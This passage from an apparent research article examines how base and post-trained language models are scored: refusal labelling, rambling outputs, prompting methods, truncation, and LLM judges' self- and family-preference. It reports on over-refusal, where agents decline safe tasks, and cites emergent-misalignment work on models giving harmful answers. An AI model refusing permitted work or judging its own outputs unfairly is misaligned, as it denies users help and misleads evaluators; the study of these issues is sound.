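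Raad and colleagues also found that misaligned answers rarely rejected a right openly. More often they used efficiency, science or risk management to justify a conclusion that violates one. Some of the labels are debatable, such as counting support for heavier policing in areas with more crime as misaligned. But a judge that relies on apologies and warnings would have little evidence for assessing such answers.

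Separate labels still don't show whether a refusal was appropriate. SafeArena addresses this by pairing each harmful task with a safe one of similar complexity. An agent that refuses everything does well on the harmful tasks but fails all the safe ones, so reporting both results shows that it refuses too much.

Another approach is to have people assess several qualities of the same answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), 480 participants evaluated 3,840 request-response pairs. Partial compliance, or giving general information without actionable details, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. An evaluation that only records whether the model refused would have no category for partial compliance.

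In the same study, the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, and the user's intent for only 0.04%. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance which requests are harmful, rather than use ratings of the answers to judge which refusals were justified.

### What a low safety score means for a base model

Suppose an evaluator gives a base model the line "How do I get into my neighbour's wifi?" The model might continue with a forum reply that explains a method, a joke about the neighbour, or a list of other questions about routers. If the continuation contains working instructions, it is harmful, whatever produced it. A low safety score is then a good reason not to offer the base model to the public.

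When a base model provides harmful instructions, this is weaker evidence about its values than when an assistant does. The assistant has usually recognised a request and complied with it, while the base model may only have continued the kind of page on which such a question tends to appear. This is an inference from how base models work, but it fits the results of Askell and colleagues, whose base models often avoided harm once a prompt showed them an assistant to imitate. A base model's low harmlessness score without such a prompt therefore at least partly reflects which document it was continuing.

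The score can also be too high. A base model that drifts off into a list of router questions gives no harmful help, but it doesn't decline either. It would probably do the same if someone asked how to change their own password. Counting this output as safe gives the model credit for a failure, much like counting needless refusals as harmlessness.

An evaluator can separate these cases by recording whether each output responds to the request and whether it contains information that would help someone do harm. The evaluator should also give both models harmless versions of the same requests, and test the base model with and without a prompt that shows it how an assistant behaves. If that prompt makes the base model decline the harmful requests but still answer the harmless ones, the base model could already tell them apart, and post-training mainly made it act on the difference without the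 prompt. If the prompted base model still writes out the wifi instructions, more of the safety gain probably comes from post-training.

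## How are base model texts scored when they ramble or do not stop?

An assistant usually outputs a single answer, but a base model may output no answer, or an answer followed by a page about something else. The evaluator therefore has to decide which part of the output the judge or rater sees, and this decision can change the score as much as any of the biases described so far.

### What base models write instead of an answer

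Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, write that a base model given a question tends to repeat it, make up more questions, add background without answering, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

A model may treat the prompt as unfinished text and continue it instead of replying. AlShikh, Daaboul and colleagues (2023), in *Becoming self-instruct*, give the example of a model that continues "What if people had 40 legs?" with "What if people had 3 eyes?" They trained a classifier to tell such continuations from replies. When the prompt was a complete instruction, the classifier counted 50% of LLaMA-7B's outputs as replies. Adding a short template around or after the instruction raised this to 77–78%, while GPT-4 reached 97%. The classifier ignores quality, so it counts even a reply full of mistakes as a reply.

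Other outputs start well and then go wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) includes examples from a model at Baidu that was given reasoning puzzles. In a puzzle about dates, the model got stuck repeating "that is March 5, 1973 minus 7 days". In a puzzle about cause and effect, it correctly answered yes, then added the web address of a finance forum and the title of a thread about calculating expected returns.

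A base model can also stop too early. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, cite earlier work to note that base models often write shorter responses than instruction-tuned ones. For each prompt, they also correlated the length of an output with its entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next token. In base models the correlation was often negative, so longer outputs contained less new information per token, as one would expect from repetition. Fine-tuning mostly shifted the correlation upward. They conclude that models learn from fine-tuning when to elaborate and when to stop, as well as what to write.

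Predictable text isn't always bad, since the last line of a calculation can be predicted from the lines before it. These results suggest that a length limit alone can't fix a base model's answers, because some need cutting and others needed another sentence.

### What three examples can do

Lin and colleagues tested how far a better prompt could close the gap. Their plain template puts the question under one heading and leaves the space under an "Answer" heading for the model to fill. Their improved prompt, called URIAL, adds general instructions and three sample questions with answers, about 670 words in all. GPT-4 marked the answers to 800 ordinary questions from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT marked the answers to 200 malicious requests for safety. These are some of the average marks:

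| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Factuality | Engagement | Safety | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, plain template | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 167 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 171 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 4.50 | 4.54 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 258 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 87 |
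| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 247 |

Post-training seems to add 0.8 points to the 70B model's helpfulness with the plain template but to subtract 0.2 with URIAL. Even the plain-template outputs aren't completely raw, because Lin and colleagues applied a mild repetition penalty to the base models but not to the chat models.

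Lin and colleagues take the results as support for the view that post-training is superficial, meaning the base model already has the knowledge and mostly learns to present it as an assistant would. But the examples also taught the model a style that judges reward. The sample answers open with a greeting and end with a friendly line or an offer of further help, and two contain a numbered list. Lin and colleagues chose this style because they had noticed that people often disliked plainer answers even when they had no factual errors.

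URIAL's general instructions also happen to match the marking scheme. They ask for well-structured, detailed answers in an engaging tone, and GPT-4 marked clarity (which includes structure), depth and engagement separately. The chat models used their developers' recommended instructions, which were not written for this scheme. This difference could explain some of URIAL's small lead, which might not appear on another benchmark.

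The row with plain examples helps separate the two explanations. Those examples show the model that it should answer, but don't demonstrate a particular style. They raised the 7B model's helpfulness score by 0.27, and URIAL raised it by a further 0.90. The whole 0.90 shouldn't be attributed to bias, because URIAL's answers were more than twice as long as those produced by plain examples, and some of the extra material was probably useful. Lin and colleagues also changed the style of the examples and the general instructions at the same time. For the 70B model, length can't be the main explanation, because URIAL added only four words to the average answer.

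The rise in factuality marks is harder to explain. It was almost as large as the rise in helpfulness marks, even though URIAL's examples contain nothing about most of the test questions. Perhaps the model made fewer mistakes when writing as a careful assistant. Or perhaps GPT-4's general impression of a response affected its factuality mark, as happened with the human raters in Hosking and colleagues' study. One published case points to the second explanation. When asked for a murder-mystery twist, Llama-2-70B-chat refused, while the base model with URIAL listed ten ideas. GPT-4 wrote that neither response contained factual information to assess, but gave the refusal 3 for factuality and the list 5.

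The borrowed style is a problem when comparing the plain template with URIAL, because the rise in score reflects both better answers and better presentation. It is less of a problem when comparing URIAL with the chat model, since the judge rewards both for that style and the effect roughly cancels, which makes this comparison a better measure of what post-training added to the content.

On safety, prompting the 70B model worked nearly as well as post-training it. The prompt's general instructions, which forbid harmful content and allow refusals, were almost enough by themselves. A shorter version of URIAL, with those instructions and only an example about renewable energy, still scored 4.88. The model therefore hardly needed a sample refusal to copy, although one of the full prompt's three sample answers politely refuses to suggest ways of torturing a friend. The 7B model needed more examples,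 scoring 4.29 with three and 4.97 with eight.

People saw little difference between the prompted base model and the chat model. Lin and colleagues showed human annotators pairs of answers to 100 questions. The annotators called 75% of the comparisons between the two 70B models a tie, preferred the base model prompted with URIAL in 16.5% and preferred the chat model in 8.4%. With so few decided comparisons, URIAL's lead could be chance, but ties were so common that these annotators would hardly have noticed which model had gone through post-training.

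### The same experiment with human raters

In an earlier counterpart to URIAL that used human raters, InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 got in-context examples. To find those examples, two members of Ouyang et al.'s team each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted their two best prompts. The team chose the prompt whose outputs scored highest on the reward model, so this choice too relied on a model of the raters' preferences. A search longer than two hours might have found a better prompt and lowered the 71% further.

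In addition, most of the test prompts were instructions, written by customers who were using early versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably hurt GPT-3, so they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, which were generally texts for the model to continue. The results hardly changed, so GPT-3 evidently didn't lose only because it failed to recognise instructions.

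Prompting can match some kinds of fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two large public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the resulting models about the same as GPT-3 with the winning prompt. However, much of both collections was classification and short question answering, while customers mostly wanted the model to write or brainstorm.

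### Three rules instead of training

Post-training leaves most of a model's word choices unchanged. Lin and colleagues went through answers written by Llama-2-7B-chat and checked which token the base model would have predicted at each position. In 77.7% of positions, the base model's most likely token was the one the chat model had written. Most of the large differences were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

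This doesn't show that the change is simple. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and the rest could still be very hard to find. The test also helps the base model a lot, because its input at each position includes everything the chat model has written so far. After "Thank you for asking! The", the text already indicates that an answer should follow.

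Hewitt and colleagues therefore tried to write the change down by hand. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They multiplied these probabilities by factors from three fixed rules, then rescaled them so that they added up to one:

- The end-of-text token becomes more likely as the answer gets longer.
- Fifteen tokens become more or less likely throughout. For example, the rule suppresses "I", "We" and "should", because the base model kept using them to turn down requests for no good reason.
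- Any token that has already appeared in the answer becomes less likely.

The opponent was the same base model, Llama-2-7B, after supervised fine-tuning on 1,030 examples. AlpacaEval's judge compared the answers, and the win rates are length-controlled:

| Llama-2-7B with | Win rate against its fine-tuned version |
|---|---|
| No rules | 2.4% |
| All three rules | 24.4% |
| No stopping rule | 10.4% |
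| No repetition rule | 14.3% |
| No changes to the fifteen tokens | 16.3% |

The three rules raised the base model's win rate by 2.6 in log-odds, leaving it 1.1 short of a 50% win rate. The rules contain no facts and work the same way for every question, so they can't have supplied knowledge the base model lacked. Most of its original deficit must therefore have had causes other than missing knowledge. Failing to stop was the largest cause that Hewitt and colleagues tested.

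There are three reasons to treat the exact figures with some caution. A length-controlled score is hard to interpret when a base model's answers differ a lot in length from the opponent's, as explained earlier. Hewitt and colleagues also adjusted the rules by hand on a separate set of prompts, so the rules may be partly fitted to what the evaluation rewards. Finally, the opponent had far less training than a commercial assistant.

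Many of the winning answers may not have been very good. Asked how US states got their names, the model with the rules described the country's size and population and then moved on to settlers looking for gold. Hewitt and colleagues printed three answers without selecting the best ones and considered only one of them, an explanation of kickball, really good, though they report that many other answers were more reasonable. A win rate of 24% therefore shows that the output had become comparable with an assistant's, but not that the base model was already a competent assistant.

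Their experiments suggest that the base model could already match answers to questions, but usually assigned a higher probability to some other continuation than to any answer. When they fine-tuned it on answers without the questions, it won 43.3% of the time against the version trained on both. Fine-tuning only on maths word problems gave a win rate of 23.7%. Fine-tuning on chess games gave 2.1%, because the model then answered nearly everything with a chess game. The base model assigned a higher probability to the real answer to a question than to an answer to some other question in 80.4% of cases, and the fine-tuned model did so in 77.4%.

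One objection is that Llama 2's pretraining data may have included instructions with answers. Hewitt and colleagues repeated the training experiments on OLMo, a weaker base model whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and reached similar conclusions. They report results with the three rules only for Llama 2.

### A right answer that the scorer rejected

Generation ends when the model produces its end-of-text token, the software detects a chosen phrase called a stop string, or the output reaches a token limit. Post-training teaches a model to produce the end-of-text token after an answer. In pretraining, the token marks the end of a whole document, and a web page rarely ends after its first answer.

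Text that rambles or does not stop can greatly distort scores even without a judge, as the Baidu case shows. Li and colleagues continued the pretraining of a model, and its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks. On the other one, a collection of reasoning puzzles called BBH, its score fell from 47.3 to 25.1, so the model seemed to have become worse at reasoning.

BBH's scoring software extracts a short answer from the output and usually requires an exact match. Li and colleagues examined 5,545 puzzles with a fixed set of possible answers:

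| | Before | After more pretraining | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text begins with the right answer | 50.39% | 69.25% | 69.31% |
| Scorer accepts such a text | 99.82% | 37.34% | 99.69% |

The model had become better at the puzzles, but most of the time when it began with the right answer, it kept writing. The extra text averaged almost 400 characters, and about 60% of the time it started with the marker that opens a web document in Baidu's training data.

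The cause was a setting in the training code. The training data had end-of-text tokens between documents, but the loss did not count errors in predicting them, so the model never learned to produce one. When Li and colleagues changed only this setting and retrained the model on the same data, its BBH score rose to 66.4.

Counting a text as correct whenever it begins with the right answer is slightly generous. One published output, for example, concludes that the answer is "(A) and (B)" when only (A) is correct. Such cases were probably rare, because the fixed model began with the right answer just as often and the scorer accepted nearly all of those texts.

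These were all base models, but the lesson should also apply to post-training. If a developer had turned the faulty model into an assistant that stops after its answer, its BBH score might have risen by 40 points, and the developer could easily have concluded that post-training had greatly improved its reasoning. The effect would usually be smaller, because most base models do learn to predict the end-of-text token.

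### Cutting the output

Evaluators often prevent this problem with a stop string. If every in-context example begins with "Question:", a base model tends to write "Question:" again after its own answer, and the software can end the output there. In the egg example, this would keep the boiling times and remove the potatoes.

A poorly chosen stop string can cut off part of an answer and change its score. A blank line often marks the end of a short answer, but it would cut a three-paragraph explanation after the first paragraph. "Question:" would cut off a quiz that the user asked for. If the correct answer is (A), stopping after the first option letter would make "(A) and (B)" count as correct.

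Token limits have a similar problem. A limit of 50 tokens might remove most of a base model's rambling but also cut off an assistant's list, while a limit of 1,000 leaves room for both the list and the rambling. The stopping rule of Hewitt and colleagues makes an ending gradually more likely instead of forcing one, so the model has a better chance of finishing its sentence.

Cutting off an output at a stop string or token limit does not help if the output never contained an answer. It also hides the model's failure to stop, which a user of the raw model would have to put up with.

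### Leaving out incoherent answers

Some studies keep the whole output and ask a judge whether it makes sense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses this method on a model that gave harmful answers after training on bad advice in a narrow domain. A judge rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-intentioned it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Without the coherence condition, gibberish that the judge scored low for alignment could count as evidence of bad values.

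Nadaf tested an instruction-tuned model, whose answers were mostly coherent, and kept the incoherent ones in the denominator. That choice could matter more for a base model, which might fail the coherence condition much more often.

Suppose a base model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are coherent, and 8 of those 40 are misaligned. An assistant gives 100 coherent answers, and 10 are misaligned. As a share of all answers, the base model's misalignment rate is 8% and the assistant's is 10%. As a share of coherent answers, the base model's rate is 20%, twice the assistant's. The rate over all answers measures how often a user would see a misaligned answer. Counting only coherent answers shows how often the model is misaligned when it is intelligible, although the 40 prompts it answered coherently may not be typical.

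The same choice affects knowledge scores. In another invented example, a base model and an assistant each get 100 factual questions. The base model answers 10 correctly and stops, answers 40 correctly but keeps writing, gets 20 wrong, and gives no recognisable answer to 30. The assistant gets 72 right and 28 wrong.

| Scoring rule | Base model | Assistant | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole output must match the answer | 10% | 72% | 62 |
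| Cut the output at the next question | 50% | 72% | 22 |
| Cut, and leave out outputs with no answer | 71% (50 of 70) | 72% | 1 |

The last row probably makes the base model look better than it is. It leaves out 30 questions for the base model but none for the assistant, and those 30 may have been the hard ones. If the assistant got 60 of the other 70 right, it scored 86% on the questions both models answered, and the gap is 14 points. Even that comparison is inconclusive, because the base model might have known some of the 30 answers and not given them. If it knew all of them, it could have scored as high as 80% on the full set, ahead of the assistant.

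## Do judges favour text from their own model family?

Even when a base model's output is cut in the right place, the judge may favour text that resembles its own writing, since it is nearly always a post-trained model itself. Self-preference means that a judge such as GPT-4 favours its own answers more than they deserve. Family preference means that it does the same for answers from a related model, such as GPT-3.5, an older model by the same developer. How often a judge picks its own answers is weak evidence of bias, because strong models often do write the better answer.

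### From self-recognition to familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of other models and humans 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose or fell accordingly. But the study had no independent measure of which summaries were better.

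*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with the voter 94.5% of the time when the voter had preferred GPT-4's own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when the voter had preferred the other model's answer. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 began its answer by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects. As the judge, GPT-4 chose this answer over GPT-3.5's plain list, which the human had preferred.

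The 52-point gap probably overstates the bias. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these comparisons, so some of the few votes against it may have been mistakes that a good judge would overrule.

Wataoka and colleagues suggested that judges favour their own text because it is familiar, not because they recognise it as their own. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. Most of the judges they tested favoured low-perplexity text more strongly than humans did, whether or not the judge had written it. They couldn't get perplexities from GPT-4, so the evidence for this explanation comes from open models.

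### Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured family preference in four families of open post-trained models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The four families' answers to each prompt formed six pairs, and a judge from each family compared every pair in both orders. With 194 prompts, this gave 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge assessed answers it had written.

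A judge's support for a family is the share of comparisons it awards to that family's answers, with a reversed verdict counting as half a win for each side. One test for bias compares the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families. The other compares the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with the other judges' support for the same Qwen answers.

| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
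| Own judge's support for the family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Own judge's average support for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| **Difference with the judge held fixed** | **+16.0 points** | **−0.4 points** |
| Other judges' average support for the family | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| **Difference with the answers held fixed** | **+7.6 points** | **+7.6 points** |

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally when each is compared with other judges rating the same answers. If we instead compare each judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of other families, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks impartial. This is because the families' answers differ in quality: the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. Part of the Qwen judge's 16-point preference for its own family therefore reflects good answers. The Yi judge looks impartial because its favouritism offsets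 the weakness of its family's answers.

The algebra shows why this works. Awuni and colleagues write the support of judge j for candidate family c as

0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is how well family c's answers do on average across the judges, and γ_jc is any extra support they get from judge j. The formula needs no term for lenient judges, because every comparison produces exactly one win. The b terms sum to zero, so the three families other than f average −b_f/3. The γ terms also sum to zero, both across the families for each judge and across the judges for each family. Holding the judge fixed therefore gives 4/3 · (b_f + γ_ff), which mixes the quality of the answers with the bias. Holding the answers fixed gives 4/3 · γ_ff, because b_f appears in both numbers and cancels.

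All four families showed a positive lift by the second method: 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 for both Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. The average was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). Replacing a family's own judge with a neutral one would probably change support by somewhat less, because the other judges favour their own families too. For example, the Gemma judge lowers Yi's support when it compares Yi with Gemma. If all four judges are equally biased, the other judges' bias accounts for a quarter of the lift, leaving about 5 points.

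A judge could also favour its own family's text because it notices real merits that other judges miss. To check, Awuni and colleagues used labels from two human researchers who didn't know which model had written which answer. Adding these labels to a regression on the pairs that could be matched only changed the same-family coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. Quality is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although the labels are a rough control because the two researchers agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

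### The likelihood explanation

Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of every answer were to each judge. Judges gave the typical token a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and about 25% in answers from other families. Adding this predictability to the regression reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Adding a predictor can change the coefficients in this kind of regression even if the predictor isn't a cause. Something else could also make an answer both more predictable and better liked. For example, a judge and another model trained on similar data may have learned the same idea of a good answer, and the judge would then find such an answer both easy to predict and convincing.

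### Order reversals and the choice of panel

These judges were also very sensitive to order, reversing their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The Gemma judge did so in 78.8%. Random error alone can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks its favourite with probability p each time gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. Gemma's rate would fit a judge that picked the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content. The rates for Qwen (42.1%) and Llama (47.3%) could be either noise or a milder position bias.

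Counting a pair as a tie when the judge reverses its verdict can hide family preference. Among pairs where the judge kept its verdict, the average lift was 21.1 points, three times the main estimate. But using only those pairs means selecting them by their outcome, and it gives more weight to the Qwen judge, which reversed its verdict less often, so the higher figure isn't a better estimate.

When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from those of a balanced panel with judges from all four families. Some of these differences must have had causes other than family favouritism, because any change of judges can flip a close verdict. A panel with only the Gemma judge differed in 58.3% of outcomes, mostly because that judge preferred the first answer.

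The average lift of 6.7 points is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points. A judge's preference for its own model family could therefore determine which of two similar assistants wins.

It isn't equally strong in every family. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models rate one another's answers, and used human ratings to account for quality. In simplified form, their regression is

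judge's rating = δ_j + β_j · human rating + γ_j (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the family)

The δ and β terms allow for judges that are stricter than people or use the scale differently. GPT and Claude judges favoured text from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low, mainly for faithfulness to the source text. The method assumes that humans and judges share all other biases, such as a preference for long answers. If they don't, the regression can wrongly count a judge's preference for a style it also writes in as self-preference.

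### How much of self-preference is just bad judging?

A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it is guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies counted many such guesses as self-preference. They repeated four of these studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, with a new baseline. The judge compared its own inferior answer with a better one, then compared another model's inferior answer to the same question with that better answer. They counted only the additional support for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

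| Judge and task | Support for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. On the news summaries, GPT-4 was more willing to vote for another model's inferior summary than for its own. (GPT-5, from the same family, decided which summaries were inferior.)

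The 10.4% reflects the old measure more than the size of the bias. That measure counted every vote for the judge's own inferior answer, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%. An excess of around 20 points, as for Qwen and Gemma in the table, is still large. If the replacement answer came from the judge's own family, subtracting the baseline would also remove family preference along with the guessing.

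Much self-preference is also correct. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, knowledge and programming questions with known answers, and looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen 2.5 72B picked its own answer to a maths problem, that answer was right about 97% of the time. It also picked its own answer in 86% of the cases where that answer was wrong, but such cases were rare. Judges were less likely to pick their own wrong answers when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, though Roytburg and colleagues found this benefit inconsistent once they applied their baseline.

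More capable models aren't reliably less biased towards their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers that two outside judges had rated within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Across 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference than the others, and sometimes showed more.

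### Hiding names and removing rubrics

More recent models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. All eight judges did this, and the difference ranged from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

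Some of these differences between judges reflect how far an answer could rise in the ranking. The other judges already ranked Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its lift of 0.97 was almost the largest possible.

Hiding the models' names didn't reduce the lift. On the same 200 questions, it averaged 1.24 positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the five-part rubric didn't reduce it either, as the lift was 1.26 on a sample of 100 questions. The judges seem to respond to something in the text itself, such as style or the choice of evidence.

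When the same study grouped judges by family, it found a lift of 1.27 positions for answers from the judges' own family. Each family's average includes the judge that wrote the answer, so this isn't separate evidence of family preference. Physicians had also not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher.

### Base models as judges and as candidates

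None of these comparisons included answers from a raw base model. Awuni and colleagues dropped a fifth family, Falcon, partly because its answers received only about 6% support, and excluded six prompts on which an answer failed a length and quality check. A base model's answers would probably fail such a check often.

When a Llama judge compares a Llama base model with its post-trained version, both candidates belong to the judge's family. A family preference that comes from shared pretraining should help both candidates and roughly cancel out, whereas one that comes from shared post-training helps only the post-trained version.

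*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint that post-training affects self-preference. It measures self-preference as a judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate three outside judges gave those answers. The official post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed self-preference of 6.1 and 7.6 points. When the researchers instead fine-tuned both base models on the same conversations, the figures were only 2.1 and 1.1 points. Models that learn from the same conversations probably also write more alike, so each judge has less basis for favouring its own answers.

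Chen, Wang and colleagues also used base models as judges, which few studies do. Llama 3.1 8B and its post-trained version answered 500 AlpacaEval questions, then each judged its own answers against the other's. The base model got sample answers in a prompt based on URIAL, and two sample verdicts when it was the judge. The base model's excess support for its own answers was 25.6 points, compared with 0.2 for the post-trained model. They conclude that post-training doesn't make self-preference worse.

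The base model may simply have been a poor judge, though. The post-trained judge chose its own answers 82.0% of the time, which implies that the outside judges chose the base model's answers about 18% of the time and the base judge chose them about 44% of the time. Random choices would have favoured them 50% of the time, giving an excess of about 32 points. The result is therefore at least as consistent with a base model that mostly chose at random as with one that favoured its own text.

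The post-trained model's 0.2-point difference doesn't show that it judged the base model fairly, either. The three outside judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) were also post-trained assistants. If all four judges gave the same bonus to text that sounds like an assistant, the subtraction would cancel it. The researchers compared the outside judges with human annotators, but only on 100 pairs of answers from two post-trained Llama models.

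Awuni and colleagues' estimator can't detect a bias that all judges share either. If every judge favours assistant-style text, that preference becomes part of b_c and looks like quality. Changing the judge reveals only preferences that differ between judges, and mixing model families on a panel averages out only those.

Judges' preference for their own model family is too small to explain much of the gap between a base model and an assistant. A same-family coefficient of 0.3 in log-odds would raise a 50% win rate to 57%, an 80% win rate to 84% and a 95% win rate to 96%. InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 was about 1.7 in log-odds. A preference for assistant-style text that all assistants share could be larger, but these studies can't measure it.

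### Do judges mark down text they can't predict?

The likelihood results suggest a possible source of such a shared preference. Post-trained judges have learned to write like assistants, so they may find a base model's text harder to predict and mark it down for that. An early result from Panickssery and colleagues gives this some support. All three judges in their study favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human, and base models learn to imitate human writing. But the judges may also have had good reasons to dislike the human summaries.

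Base text can be predictable too, however. If the software always picks the base model's most likely next token, the text may be quite easy for another model to predict. Once a model starts repeating the same phrase, a judge can predict almost every word. A judge that rated text only on predictability would give a high rating to the Baidu model's endless "that is March 5, 1973 minus 7 days". Predictability is therefore at most one of several influences on judges' ratings.

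In the nearest existing experiment, Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite answers from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in the same "attractive" style. The smaller model's excess support for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This could mean that the judge had favoured a familiar style. But if the rewriting also made the two models' answers more equal in quality, a judge that was guessing would show the same fall.

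A proper test would vary predictability while keeping quality fixed, as Awuni and colleagues also recommend. Researchers could write several versions of each answer with the same facts, length and layout, and have people confirm that none is better than the others. If the hypothesis is right, the judge should prefer the versions it predicts most easily. A second judge that predicts different versions most easily should prefer those instead, which would rule out a hidden difference in quality. Base and assistant answers that are equally good and equally predictable should win about equally often. If the assistant's answers still win more often, something other than predictability is responsible.

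An easier first step is to measure how predictable each answer is to the judge in an ordinary comparison of a base model with its post-trained version. The measurement should cover the whole output, not just the first 400 characters, because many base models begin well and drift later. If the base model's text is just as predictable to the judge as the post-trained model's, unpredictability can't be the reason the base model loses.

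## Does the result change with the judge and its prompt?

Most of the scoring errors described so far favor the post-trained model. Some scoring methods wrongly favor the base model instead, and the clearest case is a trivia test given to both base models and their chat versions.

### Base and chat models take the same trivia test

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) put 400 questions from the TriviaQA dataset to nine models in *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges*. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and four pairs of a base model and a post-trained chat model, three from Llama 2 in different sizes and one from Mistral 7B. The Mistral pair is not an exact match, because the base model is version 0.1 and the chat model is version 0.2.

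Every prompt contained five sample questions with short answers. The chat models were also told to answer concisely, in a few words, while the base models only had to continue the pattern.

Eleven language models then judged each response "correct" or "incorrect", given the question and a list of acceptable answers. Two fixed rules also scored the responses. "Exact match" accepts a response only if it is identical to an acceptable answer, ignoring capital letters. "Contains" accepts any response that includes an acceptable answer. Humans marked every response too. On a sample of 1,200 responses, three people agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

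These are some of the scores for Llama-2-13B, in percent:

| Scorer | Base | Chat | Base minus chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 72.75 | 56.5 | 16.25 |
| Exact match | 56.0 | 0.25 | 55.75 |
| Gemma 2B | 87.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 77.75 | 48.0 | 29.75 |
| Contains | 60.0 | 46.25 | 13.75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5 | 59.0 | 12.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.75 | 74.75 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.25 | 82.75 | 0.5 |

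Exact match accepted one of the chat model's 400 answers, while humans accepted 226. The chat model presumably answered in sentences despite the instruction, while the base model copied the form of the sample answers.

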